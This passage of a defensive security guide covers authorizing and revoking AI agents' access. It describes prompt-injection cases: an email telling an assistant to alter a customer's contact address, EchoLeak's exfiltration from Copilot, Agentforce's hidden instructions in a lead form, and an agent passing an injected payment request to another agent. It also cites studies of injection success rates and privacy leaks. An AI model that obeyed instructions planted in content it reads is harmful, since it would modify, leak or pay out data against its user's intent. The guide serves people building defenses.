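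An intruder who controls the broker's running software can send the same requests as the broker. Composio's attacker had that control, so customer-held keys would have limited the attacker to connections they could trigger while inside. The customer's key service would have recorded each one, and a sudden request for five thousand tokens would have been easy to notice. For Drift and Context.ai, the benefit of customer-held keys depends on whether the intruders copied stored tokens or took them from running programs, and neither company has said which.

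When customers hold the encryption key, agents stop whenever their key service is down, and if they lose the key, every user has to connect again. A large company that already runs such a service can accept this. A startup with twenty employees would probably do better with narrow scopes, address restrictions and a broker that can't display tokens.

### Testing whether a copied token works

A reviewer can check most of this with one test account. The reviewer copies the account's access token from wherever the assistant stores it and uses it to call the mail service from a laptop outside the company's network. If the call succeeds, the token is a bearer token without an address restriction, and the reviewer should note how long it keeps working. The reviewer should also test the refresh token this way, with and without the client's credentials. The vault is working if the reviewer can't get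 either token, even with the permissions of the agent's own program.

Next, the reviewer asks the agent to print its environment variables and any keys it has, then searches its logs for the test account's token, because engineers and outside monitoring services can often read those logs. The reviewer also requests a magic link for the test account at another service and checks whether the agent can read it.

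In production, the most useful alert flags any token used from somewhere other than the broker's servers. METR found that volume is a weaker signal, but an hourly limit on the records a chat integration can export would have interrupted the copying at Cloudflare.

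## Limiting what an agent can be made to do with a valid token

Suppose every identity check has worked. Dana signed in with both factors, nobody has copied her tokens, and each service runs all seven checks on every request. Her assistant holds one token for her mail and another for the customer database. She asks it to summarize the morning's messages. In one of them, a stranger asks an ordinary question about prices, then instructs any AI assistant reading the message to replace the contact address in Harlow's record with his own.

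If the model follows these instructions, the database receives a genuine token that names Dana and the assistant, along with a request to edit a record that Dana may edit, so it makes the change. The token shows for whom the assistant is acting, but not whose instructions it is following. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes the agent in this situation as authorized but the use as unintended.

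### The compiler that overwrote the bills

The problem is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a loss of data that had happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Hardy called the story "nearly true" because he had changed some inessential details.

Tymshare's customers shared a compiler that could write debugging notes to a file the customer named. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file there, including the billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging notes. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there, and the notes overwrote the billing records.

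The compiler had two sources of authority, the customer who ran it and its own permission from Tymshare, and no way to specify which one to use. Hardy called it a confused deputy. Checking file names didn't solve the problem. The compiler could have refused to write to any file in its own directory, but some people had a legitimate reason to write there. It could have refused the billing file by name, but other files were sensitive too. The engineers then added a command for switching between the two authorities, but soon found programs that needed more than two.

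The compiler had what security specialists call ambient authority, meaning it could use a permission just by naming an object and an operation. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies one object and grants permission to use it. A customer would have given the compiler a capability for the notes file, but couldn't have sent the notes to the billing file without a capability for that file too.

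Dana's assistant has ambient authority over everything her tokens cover. When it requests a change to a record, the database allows the change because Dana could make it. The stranger can't access the database himself, but the assistant can, and it reads what he wrote.

The problem can get worse when agents delegate work to other agents. In an example from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, and one email contains text asking for a payment. The agent passes this request to a finance agent without the read-only limit, and the payment tool receives a valid credential and pays. The payment service can authenticate the caller, but it can't detect that the request came from text in an email.

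Hardy could find the fault in the compiler because its code did the same thing every time, but a language model is harder to repair. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C explains why. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form. Developers can prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. A language model receives instructions and data as one run of text and predicts what comes next, so there may never be an equally complete fix for prompt injection. He calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises builders to limit what a misled model can do. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he writes, it may be a poor use for a language model.

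### EchoLeak

In January 2025, the security company Aim Security found that an outsider could get internal data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams, by emailing a user. The user didn't have to open the email. Copilot read it along with the user's other material, followed the instructions hidden in the email, and put internal data into a web address that led outside the company. Aim Security named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

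Copilot opened only what the victim had permission to open, so the access checks worked as designed, but nothing checked where the answer was going. *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* (Kolhe, 2026) describes the flaw this way. Narrower permissions for the victim would therefore have reduced the loss, but data could still have leaked by the same route.

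Goldman's *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (2025) reports that Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found further problems in May. Aim Security waited until Microsoft had finished before publishing on 11 June. The Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE lists the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10 in its vulnerability database entry, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). Microsoft said that the flaw had affected no customers, but the possible loss was large. In *EchoLeak*, Aim Security lists the whole chat history and the files Copilot had fetched among the data at risk, and considers it very likely that organizations using the default settings were exposed.

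Microsoft has since recorded and fixed another Copilot flaw, *CVE-2026-42824*. It describes this flaw in nearly the same words, as a command injection that let an unauthorized attacker disclose information over a network. The similar wording doesn't establish that the two flaws had the same cause.

A list of approved destinations helps, but someone has to maintain it. Kolhe recounts a 2025 flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce that let an outsider hide instructions in a web form for new sales leads. When an employee later asked the agent about that lead, it also followed the hidden instructions. Salesforce's list of trusted web domains still included one whose registration had lapsed, so an outsider could buy it for $5 and receive the data.

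### Answering a group with one member's access

Data can also reach the wrong people without an attack. South gives the example of a chief financial officer whose agent answers questions in a chat channel where only the officer is allowed to see salaries. If someone asks about the pay budget, the agent can fetch the salary file with the officer's access and post its contents to the whole channel.

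OAuth assumes that an application returns data to the person who authorized it. In a channel, the agent must be limited to the permissions shared by everyone who will read the reply, and South found no widely used protocol that does this. Kolhe recommends that the platform first look up the channel's members, work out what every member may see, and issue the agent a token for only that. A salary file that some members may not see then never reaches the model. Kolhe runs product strategy for AI agents at Okta, which sells this kind of permission engine, but checking permissions first makes sense whoever supplies the engine, because a filter that scans finished replies has to recognize every form in which a salary might appear.

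Telling the model to be discreet isn't a substitute for limiting what the agent can do. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that most models are trained to talk with one user at a time, so they have no reliable record of which information belongs to whom. It cites a study in which models leaked private information in roughly 40% of meeting summaries despite explicit privacy instructions. The study is older and newer models may do better, but even a low average leak rate isn't enough protection for a salary file.

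An agent with memory needs the same rule for stored items. In the design in *Authorization Before Context* (2026), each item lists the people allowed to see it, and the program gives an item to the model only if everyone now in the channel is on its list. If the program can't determine who is present, it uses only public items.

In a channel of 200 people, the information that everyone can access may include little beyond the company's public website, and employees will then find the agent useless. A reasonable alternative is for the agent to reply privately to the person who asked, using that person's own access. The builder also has to decide how to handle people who join the channel later, since many chat tools show them its history.

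### Whether an agent can do only what its user could

An agent that inherits a user's token has no more permissions than the user. This limit is useful, and people who build such agents often cite it in their defense. A message in Dana's inbox can't get her assistant into the payroll system, because Dana has no access to payroll. Delegation can tighten the limit further, as when the assistant kept only three of her 12 kinds of action.

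But Dana's permissions suit someone working at human speed. Suppose she may edit 4,000 customer records. At one a minute, changing them all would take her 67 hours, and somebody would notice on the first day. An assistant making ten changes a second would finish in less than seven minutes. South describes an advertising agent that turns one sentence from an analyst into hundreds of calls within seconds, pausing campaigns and moving money.

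An agent also connects services that each check only the requests made to them. The mail service lets Dana read, the database lets her view customers, and the chat tool lets her post. None of these checks detects that the assistant has copied a customer list from the database and is about to send it through the chat tool. In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) stress that each of these steps needs its own authorization, because permission to read a document need not include permission to send it.

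The defense is weakest for actions the user would never have chosen. Dana's company lets her delete Harlow's record because it trusts her not to do it on a stranger's advice. The assistant inherits the permission without her judgment. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) ran 500 attacks against each of four models in each of two settings. On average, the attacks succeeded 91% of the time against agents that decided one step at a time and 79% against agents that planned first. The attacks were carefully crafted, and the models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, are no longer the newest, so the figures don't predict how often messages in a real mailbox would mislead a current assistant. They are still a good reason not to make the model the last check.

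### A token for each task

A token that covers one task restores something of Hardy's capability, because it identifies the object as well as the permission. For the Harlow request, the authorization server could issue a token like this invented one:

```
{
  "sub": "dana-4471",
  "aud": "customer-database",
  "scope": "delivery_date.update",
  "record": "harlow-tools",
  "max_uses": 1,
  "exp": 1794214830,
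  "act": { "sub": "sales-assistant" }
}
```

The token permits one change to one field of one record and expires 30 seconds after nine. The fields "record" and "max_uses" are custom additions, so they protect nothing unless the database checks them. If the assistant has no other token for the database, it can't change Harlow's contact address, whatever the stranger writes in the email.

Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, measured how much such limits help. In each trial, a model working on a task read a hostile text and chose its next action. Hagverdiyev recorded the resulting request and submitted it to the same service under four kinds of authorization. Because a model may choose differently each time, running it again for each kind would have mixed random variation in its choices with the effect of the token.

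The test used 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments, and five small models that can run on an ordinary computer. After reading the hostile text, the models chose 2,054 actions outside their task. With a broad token, the service carried out 1,649 of them, and harmful actions made up 8.9% to 37.8% of decisions, depending on the model. With a token limited to the task's actions and resources, the service carried out none. The result was also zero with DPoP, which binds the token to a key, and with an external policy program, so neither improved on the limits alone in this test. This is expected for DPoP, because the misled agent is the token's rightful holder and can sign the proof.

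A zero from a service that enforces a correct limit isn't surprising either. The cost to useful work is more informative. The service never refused a request that the task allowed. After a refusal, the models took a safe next step in 54% to 100% of attempts, though a safe step is not a finished task. For finished tasks, Hagverdiyev ran six tasks from AgentDojo, a public test of agents in simulated workplaces, for 24 runs under each condition:

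| Condition | Token | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | Broad | 9 of 24 | 0 |
| No attack | Limited to the task | 9 of 24 | 0 |
| Attack | Broad | 5 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Attack | Limited to the task | 6 of 24 | 0 |

The limits did not reduce task success in this test, but the models failed most of the tasks even without them, and a test this small could miss a moderate reduction. Hagverdiyev wrote the limits by hand, knowing each task in advance. A company would have to produce them for whatever Dana types, and Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent often learns what it needs only after it has looked at something.

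The most useful rule is to set the limits before the model reads any outside text. A program can match Dana's sentence to a prepared task such as "update a delivery date" and request the tokens for that task. A model may help with the matching as long as it has seen only her sentence. If the assistant later needs more access, it should have to ask for an extension, and an email should not be able to grant it.

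### Separating reading from acting

David C recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. The rule came out of an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. For example, a stranger can't edit Harlow's record, so the assistant shouldn't be able to edit it while reading a stranger's email.

For Dana's request, one model call reads the messages. Its only tool is the mail search, and it must return a date in a fixed format. Ordinary code checks that the result is only a date. A second step, which does not receive the email, puts the date in the record, so the stranger's instructions cannot pass from the first step to the database.

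He could still write to Dana in Harlow's name and give a false date. The separation prevents his text from determining which action is taken, but the action still uses the date he supplies. Zhou and Zhang likewise distinguish information that can properly influence a decision from the authority to approve one. The program can reduce this risk by accepting dates only from the address already in Harlow's record and showing Dana the message it used.

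An agent's read access also needs limits, since EchoLeak didn't involve changing any record. While an agent has outside text in its context, it shouldn't be able to send messages or load web addresses supplied by that text. That includes images and link previews, which a chat tool may fetch without anyone clicking. Kolhe describes a 2025 flaw in Anthropic's MCP server for Slack that let Slack's preview program deliver stolen data by fetching a link the agent had posted.

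### Fixed checks outside the model

Some work can't be divided so neatly, and then a program has to examine each call the model proposes. Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AgentCap*, built such a program for agents that use MCP. It issues a token for a single call only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The program hasn't isolated the agent for earlier misbehavior.
2. The tool is on the approved list.
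3. Sensitive details, such as the recipient of a payment, don't come only from untrusted text.
4. The purpose the agent states is one the policy allows for that tool.
5. The agent's trust score is high enough.
6. The agent has already completed any required earlier step.
7. The token wouldn't give the agent a forbidden combination of permissions, such as reading customer data and sending messages outside the company.

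The stated purpose proves little, because the model supplies it. Checking where a detail came from does the most to stop the stranger. The address he gives for Harlow appears only in his email, so the program would refuse to write it into the record, but it would accept an address that Dana had typed herself.

That check can also block legitimate requests. If Dana asks the assistant to pay a new supplier's invoice, the account number may appear only in the invoice. Her delivery date also comes only from an email, so a policy that protected dates would have blocked her Monday request. The builder has to choose which details to protect, and contact addresses and account numbers are better candidates than dates. For a new supplier, the program can ask Dana to confirm the account number.

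Suresh and Gao tested the system on two benchmarks, the full AgentDojo (949 attacks) and InjecAgent (1,054 attacks). The system lowered the attack success rate for both models they tried, to zero for agents that used GPT-5.4. They ran each condition once. In their own controlled scenarios, the program blocked every unauthorized action and allowed every legitimate one. They acknowledge that the result depends on the policy, because the program will apply even a rule that wrongly marks a source as trusted.

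A policy can also be too strict without anyone noticing until work stops. Suresh and Gao ran their tool for checking policies in advance on their own banking example and found that conflicting rules made one permission impossible to obtain. The trust score needs similar care. It starts at 0.8 and loses 30% with each refusal or other anomaly, so under the default settings the program isolates an agent after three. An outsider who can provoke three refusals with three emails could presumably switch off Dana's assistant, which would be less harmful than a theft but still a nuisance.

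### Asking Dana again before a risky action

For a few actions, the platform should ask Dana to prove her identity again and approve the exact operation. Asking for this proof is step-up authentication. It suits actions that are hard to undo or that give someone lasting access:

| Action | Why it needs a new approval | What the prompt must show |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | The company may not get the money back | Payee, account number, amount, and whether the account is new |
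| New user | The account outlasts the token that created it | Name, email address and role |
| Role change | It widens everything the person does later | The person, the old role and the new one |
| Export | Nobody can recall a copied file | Number of records, fields and destination |

South recommends a standard called Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), which lets an agent pause and request approval on a device the user already trusts. Suppose the assistant tries to export Dana's customer list:

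1. The database refuses the request because exports need a new approval.
2. Ordinary code writes a description from the fields of the request, such as "Export 4,000 customer records to an address outside the company".
3. The authorization server sends the description to the phone Dana registered before the conversation began.
4. Dana unlocks the prompt with a fingerprint or PIN and approves or refuses.
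5. If she approves, the server issues a token that works once, for that export only.
6. The database compares the export with the approved description and refuses any difference.

The separate device protects against an impostor approving the request himself, as the attacker did at ServiceNow. In 2026, Okta's tests showed that someone who had taken over the chat account of an agent's owner could get the agent to reveal credentials despite the model's safeguards, according to IT Brew's *How Okta exposed open source AI agents’ security flaws*. A confirmation sent to that account would have gone to the intruder.

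The separate device doesn't protect against the stranger's email, because in that case the real Dana holds the phone. She can stop the export only if the prompt shows what will happen. The model must not write that description, because the text that misled it into exporting the list could also mislead it into calling the export a backup. A new payee can also call itself "Harlow Tools", so the prompt should show the account number and mark the payee as new.

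Some existing systems tie an approval to a single operation. Zhou and Zhang describe SUDP, in which a separate component holds the user's credentials and carries out only the operation the user approved. South describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which turns the user's approval of a particular purchase into a signed record. An approval should also expire quickly, and the service should check the conditions again before acting. A single-use token prevents a second payment if the assistant retries because it never received a reply.

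Dana will stop reading approval prompts if she gets forty a day. South considers approving every call unworkable for fast agents and prefers limits that the service enforces automatically, such as a budget or a list of permitted targets. The two methods work well together. Dana's assistant could change up to 20 delivery dates a day without asking, and a larger batch would produce one prompt with the whole list. On Friday night, while she is asleep, the assistant should finish what it can within its limits and leave the export for Monday.

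### Testing the limits with a hostile email

A reviewer can send a test account a message from an outside address with a harmless instruction, such as adding a word to the notes of a dummy record, and then ask the assistant to summarize the mailbox. The reviewer should record separately whether the model attempted the change and whether the service refused it. If the model ignored the instruction, the test doesn't show whether the service would have refused the change, and a differently worded message might succeed.

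To test the limits, the reviewer takes the tokens the assistant held during the summary and uses them to send the forbidden request to the database without the model. The database should refuse it every time. The reviewer then asks for an export and tries to approve it from the chat window, which should have no effect. Finally, the reviewer changes one detail of an approved operation before it runs, and the operation should fail.

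In production, refused calls are worth an alert even though the limit worked. David C expects attackers to need several attempts to refine an attack, so the first refusals may come before the message that succeeds.

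## Revoking access and tracing what an agent did

Dana's last day at the company is Friday 27 November. At 17:00 an administrator disables her account, and she can no longer sign in to anything that relies on the company's identity provider. Two AI tools still have access she gave them. The company's assistant holds an access token and a refresh token for her mail. An outside note-taking agent, which she connected without telling anyone, has a grant (a standing permission, usually backed by a refresh token) at the customer database, which runs its own authorization server. She also pasted an API key for the company's shipping service into the note-taking agent.

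### What stops when the account closes

| What Dana leaves behind | Effect of disabling her account | When it stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Her session with the identity provider | She can get no new tokens through it | At once |
| Her browser session with another application | None, unless the application learns of the change | When the application ends the session |
| The assistant's access token for mail | Often none | When it expires, usually within an hour |
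| The assistant's refresh token | The provider refuses it | At its next use |
| The note-taking agent's grant at the database | None, unless the database learns of the change | When someone cancels it |
| The API key | None | When someone deletes it |

Microsoft tells administrators to disable the account, revoke the user's refresh tokens and disable the user's registered devices. Disabling the account would by itself stop the assistant's next refresh, because Entra ID checks at each refresh whether the user is still authorized. Revoking the tokens as well prevents them from working if someone re-enables the account later.

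Entra ID can't end a session that another application opened in Dana's browser, and that application may not send her back to Entra ID while its own session lasts. Microsoft's provisioning service, which typically runs every 20 to 40 minutes, can remove her from connected applications, but the company has to set this up for each application.

Companies that use Google Workspace often suspend an account so that they can still access its files. Google's *Suspend a user temporarily* explains that an administrator can restore the account at any time. According to Nudge Security's *OAuth grants* (2023), suspension doesn't delete the user's grants. If an administrator briefly reactivates the account to fetch a document, every tool with offline access can reach the data again. Nudge Security sells software for this problem, but Google's own checklist for departing employees also lists revoking application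 tokens as a separate step.

### Why a new password may not help

If Dana were staying but suspected that someone had stolen a token, she would probably change her password. At Microsoft, the effect depends on who changes it and where. Microsoft treats programs that authenticate with their own credentials, as most hosted AI tools do, differently from programs that can't keep a secret, such as desktop applications. For a hosted tool, the rules are:

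| Change | The tool's refresh token |
|---|---|
| Dana changes her own password | Keeps working |
| Dana resets a forgotten password herself | Keeps working |
| An administrator resets it in the Azure portal | Keeps working |
| An administrator resets it in the Entra admin center | Stops working |
| An administrator revokes all her refresh tokens | Stops working |

Two administrators could therefore reset the same password on different pages and get different results. Only the last action in the table is reliable, because it covers every kind of client.

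When a user changes their Google password, Google cancels the access and refresh tokens that cover mail, according to its *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change*. Scripts built on Google's Apps Script keep their access even if they read mail, and app passwords also keep working. Grants for Drive, calendar, contacts and photos stay connected too, according to the technology site Notebookcheck. If Dana had connected one agent to her mail and another to her calendar, changing her password would cut off the first but not the second.

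A hosted tool's grant survives when its user changes her own Microsoft password, but a grant for Google mail may not. Material Security, which sells monitoring software, overstated this in an article for The Hacker News when it wrote that grants "don't reset when passwords change".

### An hour against three months

Suppose the assistant renewed its access token at 16:59, one minute before the administrator revoked the refresh token. The access token lasts an hour, so a thief with a copy can read Dana's mail until 17:59. Entra ID's access tokens can last up to 90 minutes, which would extend the thief's access to 18:29.

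Nobody has canceled the note-taking agent's grant at the customer database. If the company reviews its connected applications every quarter and the next review is on 26 February, the grant will stay open for 91 days. Expiry dates may not shorten this, because an active agent keeps renewing its access. Microsoft's refresh tokens, for example, last 90 days by default, but Microsoft issues a new one each time a token is used. The old token also stays valid, so a stolen copy can keep working alongside the agent's.

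An hour is long enough for a program to do serious damage. The open grant also exposes every customer and price the company adds until February. Shorter-lived access tokens reduce the first exposure but not the second, so a team with limited time should start with the grants.

### Telling everyone that a token is dead

RFC 7009 is the OAuth standard for canceling a token. The client sends the token to the authorization server, which invalidates it. A well-built assistant does this when a user clicks "Disconnect". The standard helps Dana's company less because the company doesn't have the note-taking agent's token to send.

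An RFC 7009 revocation request also notifies only the authorization server. ERNW's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026) explains why a mail service may still accept the revoked token. If the token is a random string, the service has to check it with the authorization server, which reports that it is no longer valid. The service doesn't make this check for a signed token like Dana's. Entra ID supports neither RFC 7009 nor the standard for checking a token's status, because Microsoft considers the overhead of checking on every request too high.

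Composio's clean-up after its May breach is the best available evidence of how revocation goes in practice. The broker revoked what it could across about 100 kinds of connection, but Composio reported three problems:

- It couldn't revoke under 5% of connections. Google, for instance, refused to cancel tokens for applications that an administrator had approved for a whole company, or whose client registration someone had deleted, although the tokens still worked. If the 5% applies to all of Composio's active connections, it could mean tens of thousands.
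- It couldn't revoke most API keys. Their owners had to change them at the service that issued them. Composio also asked more than 50 providers to look for exposed credentials and cancel them.
- Deleting a connection in Composio didn't guarantee that the token was dead. Customers had to use a separate function that asks the provider to revoke it.

The owner who is supposed to change Dana's API key has just left, so someone who administers the shipping service has to find the key and delete it. This is much easier if the service records who created each key. Google's refusals also suggest that a company retiring an agent should revoke the agent's tokens before deleting its client registration.

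### Shared Signals and CAEP

The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework lets the identity provider contact the other services itself. Cappalli and Tulshibagwale (2025), in *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0*, define the events it can send about sessions, credentials and devices. The profile, known as CAEP, covers "human or robotic users", so an event can concern an agent as well as Dana. When the administrator revokes Dana's sessions, the identity provider could send the customer database a signed message like this invented one (real event names are web addresses):

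```
{
  "iss": "company-identity-provider",
  "aud": "customer-database",
  "iat": 1795798805,
  "jti": "b81Zk0...",
  "sub_id": { "format": "opaque", "id": "dana-4471" },
  "events": {
    "session-revoked": { "event_timestamp": 1795798800 }
  }
}
```

The database checks the signature, matches the identifier to its own record of Dana and ends her sessions. The note-taking agent doesn't use her browser session, so the database must also cancel the grants she gave to other programs, a step developers could easily miss. WorkOS's *Continuous access evaluation and B2B SaaS. Here's what to build* (2026) advises developers to start with two events from a companion standard, "account disabled" and "credential compromised", because the right response to both is to revoke everything.

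The OpenID Foundation finalized the specifications in September 2025, and eight implementations worked together at a conference soon afterwards, according to its *Top firms test interoperability of final SSF and CAEP*. Support was still patchy in July 2026, when WorkOS reported that Okta could send events, Google Workspace could receive them only in a closed beta, and the open-source server Keycloak had an experimental sender and an unfinished receiver. A buyer should also ask which events a product handles, since the foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) doesn't require support for every use it describes.

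Microsoft has the most mature version, Continuous Access Evaluation (CAE), in which Entra ID notifies services such as Exchange about disabled accounts, password changes and revoked sessions. ERNW, a German security company, measured how quickly tokens stopped working after these events, testing each combination of service and event three times. SharePoint and Teams mostly rejected the tokens within 10 to 40 seconds, while Exchange often took up to five minutes. Microsoft warns of delays of up to 15 minutes, which for Dana's mail is still far better than an hour.

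Few agents get this benefit. ERNW obtained readable tokens for 740 Microsoft services and found CAE support in 33 of them. Developers outside Microsoft have no public way to add CAE support to their own services, so an MCP server that accepts Entra ID tokens won't be notified that Dana has left. The client must also request a CAE token, and a thief with a stolen refresh token can request an ordinary one instead. CAE doesn't cover guest accounts.

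CAE tokens can last up to 28 hours, and specialists disagree about whether that is a weakness. Graslie, in *Where Continuous Access Evaluation Stops Being Continuous*, argues that a long-lived token the company can revoke is safer than a short-lived one it can't. ERNW replies, in effect, that this holds only if an event fires. Graslie's argument works for Dana's departure, because disabling her account sends an event, but it works poorly for an unnoticed theft, because nobody has yet done anything to trigger one. Only seven of the 33 services issued the longer tokens. A company can restore the usual lifetime by setting any value for "Sign-in frequency" in its access policy.

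In its announcement of a kill switch for agents, Okta promises to instantly revoke all of a misbehaving agent's access tokens. But in a support article, Okta explains that suspicious behavior doesn't trigger the switch, and that an administrator must disable the agent's record, its linked application and the associated authorization server. These steps stop the agent from getting new tokens, so a company should test whether the agent's existing tokens still work.

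*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a way for an identity provider to ask any authorization server to cancel all of one user's tokens. Dana's company needs this from the customer database. The February draft expired on 29 August.

### Agents the company doesn't know about

A company can't cancel a grant it has never heard of. The Hacker News' *Bring Your Own Agent* (2026) lists the ways employees connect personal agents to work systems, and closing Dana's account would affect each of them differently:

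- Approving the agent on a consent screen leaves a grant that an administrator can find and cancel, at least at the company's main identity provider.
- An assistant that works by text message may link to her accounts in the same way, but the employer has no part in the conversation.
- If the agent signs in with her saved passwords, the service sees what looks like Dana. Disabling her account stops this wherever single sign-on is the only way in, but a separate password keeps working.
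- API keys and personal access tokens survive until someone deletes them.
- An agent on her own laptop can use whatever that laptop is signed in to and can read any files already stored there.

Okta offers to find unmanaged agents by watching for consent screens in browsers the company controls. This wouldn't catch a connection an employee made on a personal phone. In Material Security's survey, 45% of organizations did nothing to monitor access grants at scale, and 33% tracked them by hand.

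Companies would have fewer unapproved agents to find if employees had an approved way to connect them. Okta's Cross App Access sends each connection between an agent and an application through the company's identity provider, so the company has a record of the connection and can end it. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in June that more than 25 software makers had signed on, including Slack, Atlassian and the makers of Claude and Cursor. In August Okta (2026) added the feature to its ordinary single sign-on plans. A personal agent that logs in with a saved password bypasses it.

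### Two lines for one deletion

On the Monday after Dana leaves, a colleague finds that Harlow's customer record is gone. The database log puts the deletion at 16:40 on Friday, twenty minutes before her account closed. Depending on how the company built its assistant, the entry might take either of these invented forms:

```
16:40:12  DELETE  customer/harlow-tools  user=dana-4471

16:40:12  DELETE  customer/harlow-tools  user=dana-4471
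          actor=sales-assistant  token_id=c93f7a
```

From the first line, an investigator can conclude only that the database accepted a request as Dana's, though her manager may read it as sabotage by a departing employee. Dana may have clicked "Delete" herself, the assistant or her note-taking agent may have replayed her token, or a thief may have used a copy of her credentials.

The second line, which takes the assistant's name from the token's actor claim, lets the investigator rule out a click on the database's own page. Someone used a token that the authorization server had issued to the assistant for Dana. The line doesn't show that she asked for the deletion. For that, the investigator needs the assistant's own log and can look up the token's serial number, "c93f7a", there:

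- If Dana had typed "clear out the duplicate customers", the model probably misjudged which records were duplicates.
- If she had asked for a summary of her mail, one of the messages may have contained instructions to delete the record.
- If the assistant made no such request, someone probably copied the token and used it elsewhere.
- If the conversation came from a chat account that she doesn't recognize, the fault lies in account linking.

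The serial number matters because timestamps in two logs rarely match to the second, and a busy assistant may make several calls within the same second. The company should log the serial number but never the token.

A test in Okta's *An AI agent is not a service app* (2026) shows how recording only the user's name can mislead. An engineer was allowed to read only his own salary. His agent, which Okta had set up as an ordinary application, requested access to everyone's salary and received a token with that permission under the engineer's name. A log that kept only the name would show him reading the chief executive's pay, which he had no right to do. When Okta gave the agent its own identity, the server refused the same request, and tokens for permitted requests named both the engineer and the agent. Okta sells the second arrangement and chose the policies in both, but the decoded tokens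 clearly show the difference in the records.

Some actions leave no trace, such as the reads that Microsoft's old Actor tokens allowed. An intruder can also delete the traces that other actions leave, as Cloudflare's attackers did with their export job. An agent's token should therefore never carry permission to delete jobs or logs.

### Signs of misuse

The most reliable alert is for activity after the user has left. Dana's account closed at 17:00 and ordinary access tokens last at most 90 minutes after that, so any request in her name after 18:30 needs an explanation. The cause will often be a forgotten grant, which is still worth finding. To catch these requests, the company has to collect every service's logs in one place and compare them with the list of closed accounts, because the customer database may have no record that she left.

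A new client address is a strong sign of misuse for a hosted assistant but a weak one for Dana's laptop. Composio published 24 addresses its attacker had used and the hours of the attack on GitHub connections, 1:05 to 9:15 a.m. Pacific time, so that customers could search their own logs. Searching only for those addresses would miss an attacker who also used others, so an investigator should look for any unfamiliar address during those hours.

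Bulk reads are harder to judge because an agent preparing a quarterly report legitimately reads many records. They should be compared with the same agent's past behavior on the same task. If an assistant normally opens five customer records per request and suddenly opens 4,000, someone should call its user. Preparatory lookups like those at Cloudflare are another warning sign, since a chat integration has little reason to count users or check request limits.

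Google Workspace records an event whenever a user authorizes an application or someone revokes its access. A guide by hackidle suggests looking for unfamiliar applications, odd permissions, and approvals outside business hours. The time of day can help identify suspicious approvals because a person has to give them. It is nearly useless for judging an agent's own requests, since an agent may be meant to work outside business hours, as Dana's assistant was on Friday nights.

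### A timed drill

A team can find out how long this takes by practicing on a test account. A colleague who won't take part in the search connects the account to six AI tools in different ways, including one that reaches only the calendar, one that connects directly to the customer database, one that goes through a token broker, and one that uses a pasted API key. She keeps the list of tools and a copy of each credential to herself. The team then starts timing its search.

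1. Find the connections. The team checks the list of connected applications at the identity provider, then each important service's own list, the broker's records and the API keys created under the account. In Google's admin console, the user's security section lists the applications she has authorized, according to Google's *How authorized access works*.
2. Cancel them one at a time, leaving the account open for now. The team uses the broker's revoke function instead of deleting the connection, and deletes the API key at the service that issued it.
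3. Test every credential. The colleague tries each refresh token, which should fail with an error such as "invalid_grant". She presents each access token to its service once a minute and notes when the service first refuses it, then tries the API key. A success message from a revocation request isn't enough, because RFC 7009 servers also send one for a token they don't recognize.
4. Close the account. In Entra ID, an administrator clears "Account enabled", saves the change and selects "Revoke sessions", as Entra Diff's *Users Revoke Access* (2026) sets out. The person on call needs the right role, and closing an administrator's account takes a more powerful one than closing Dana's.
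5. Reopen the account the next day and try the refresh tokens again. Any that work belong to grants the team missed.
6. Sign in as the test user and try to reconnect one of the tools. 1Password's *Block third-party apps in Google Workspace* points out that a user can approve an application again after an administrator revokes it, unless the administrator also blocks it.

Step 2 comes before step 4 because closing the account first would make a missed grant look canceled. In a real attack, the team closes the account first because that stops the most access fastest. The team should record how long each service took to refuse its credential and how many connections the team never found. A second drill a few months later, with six different tools, will show whether either figure has improved.
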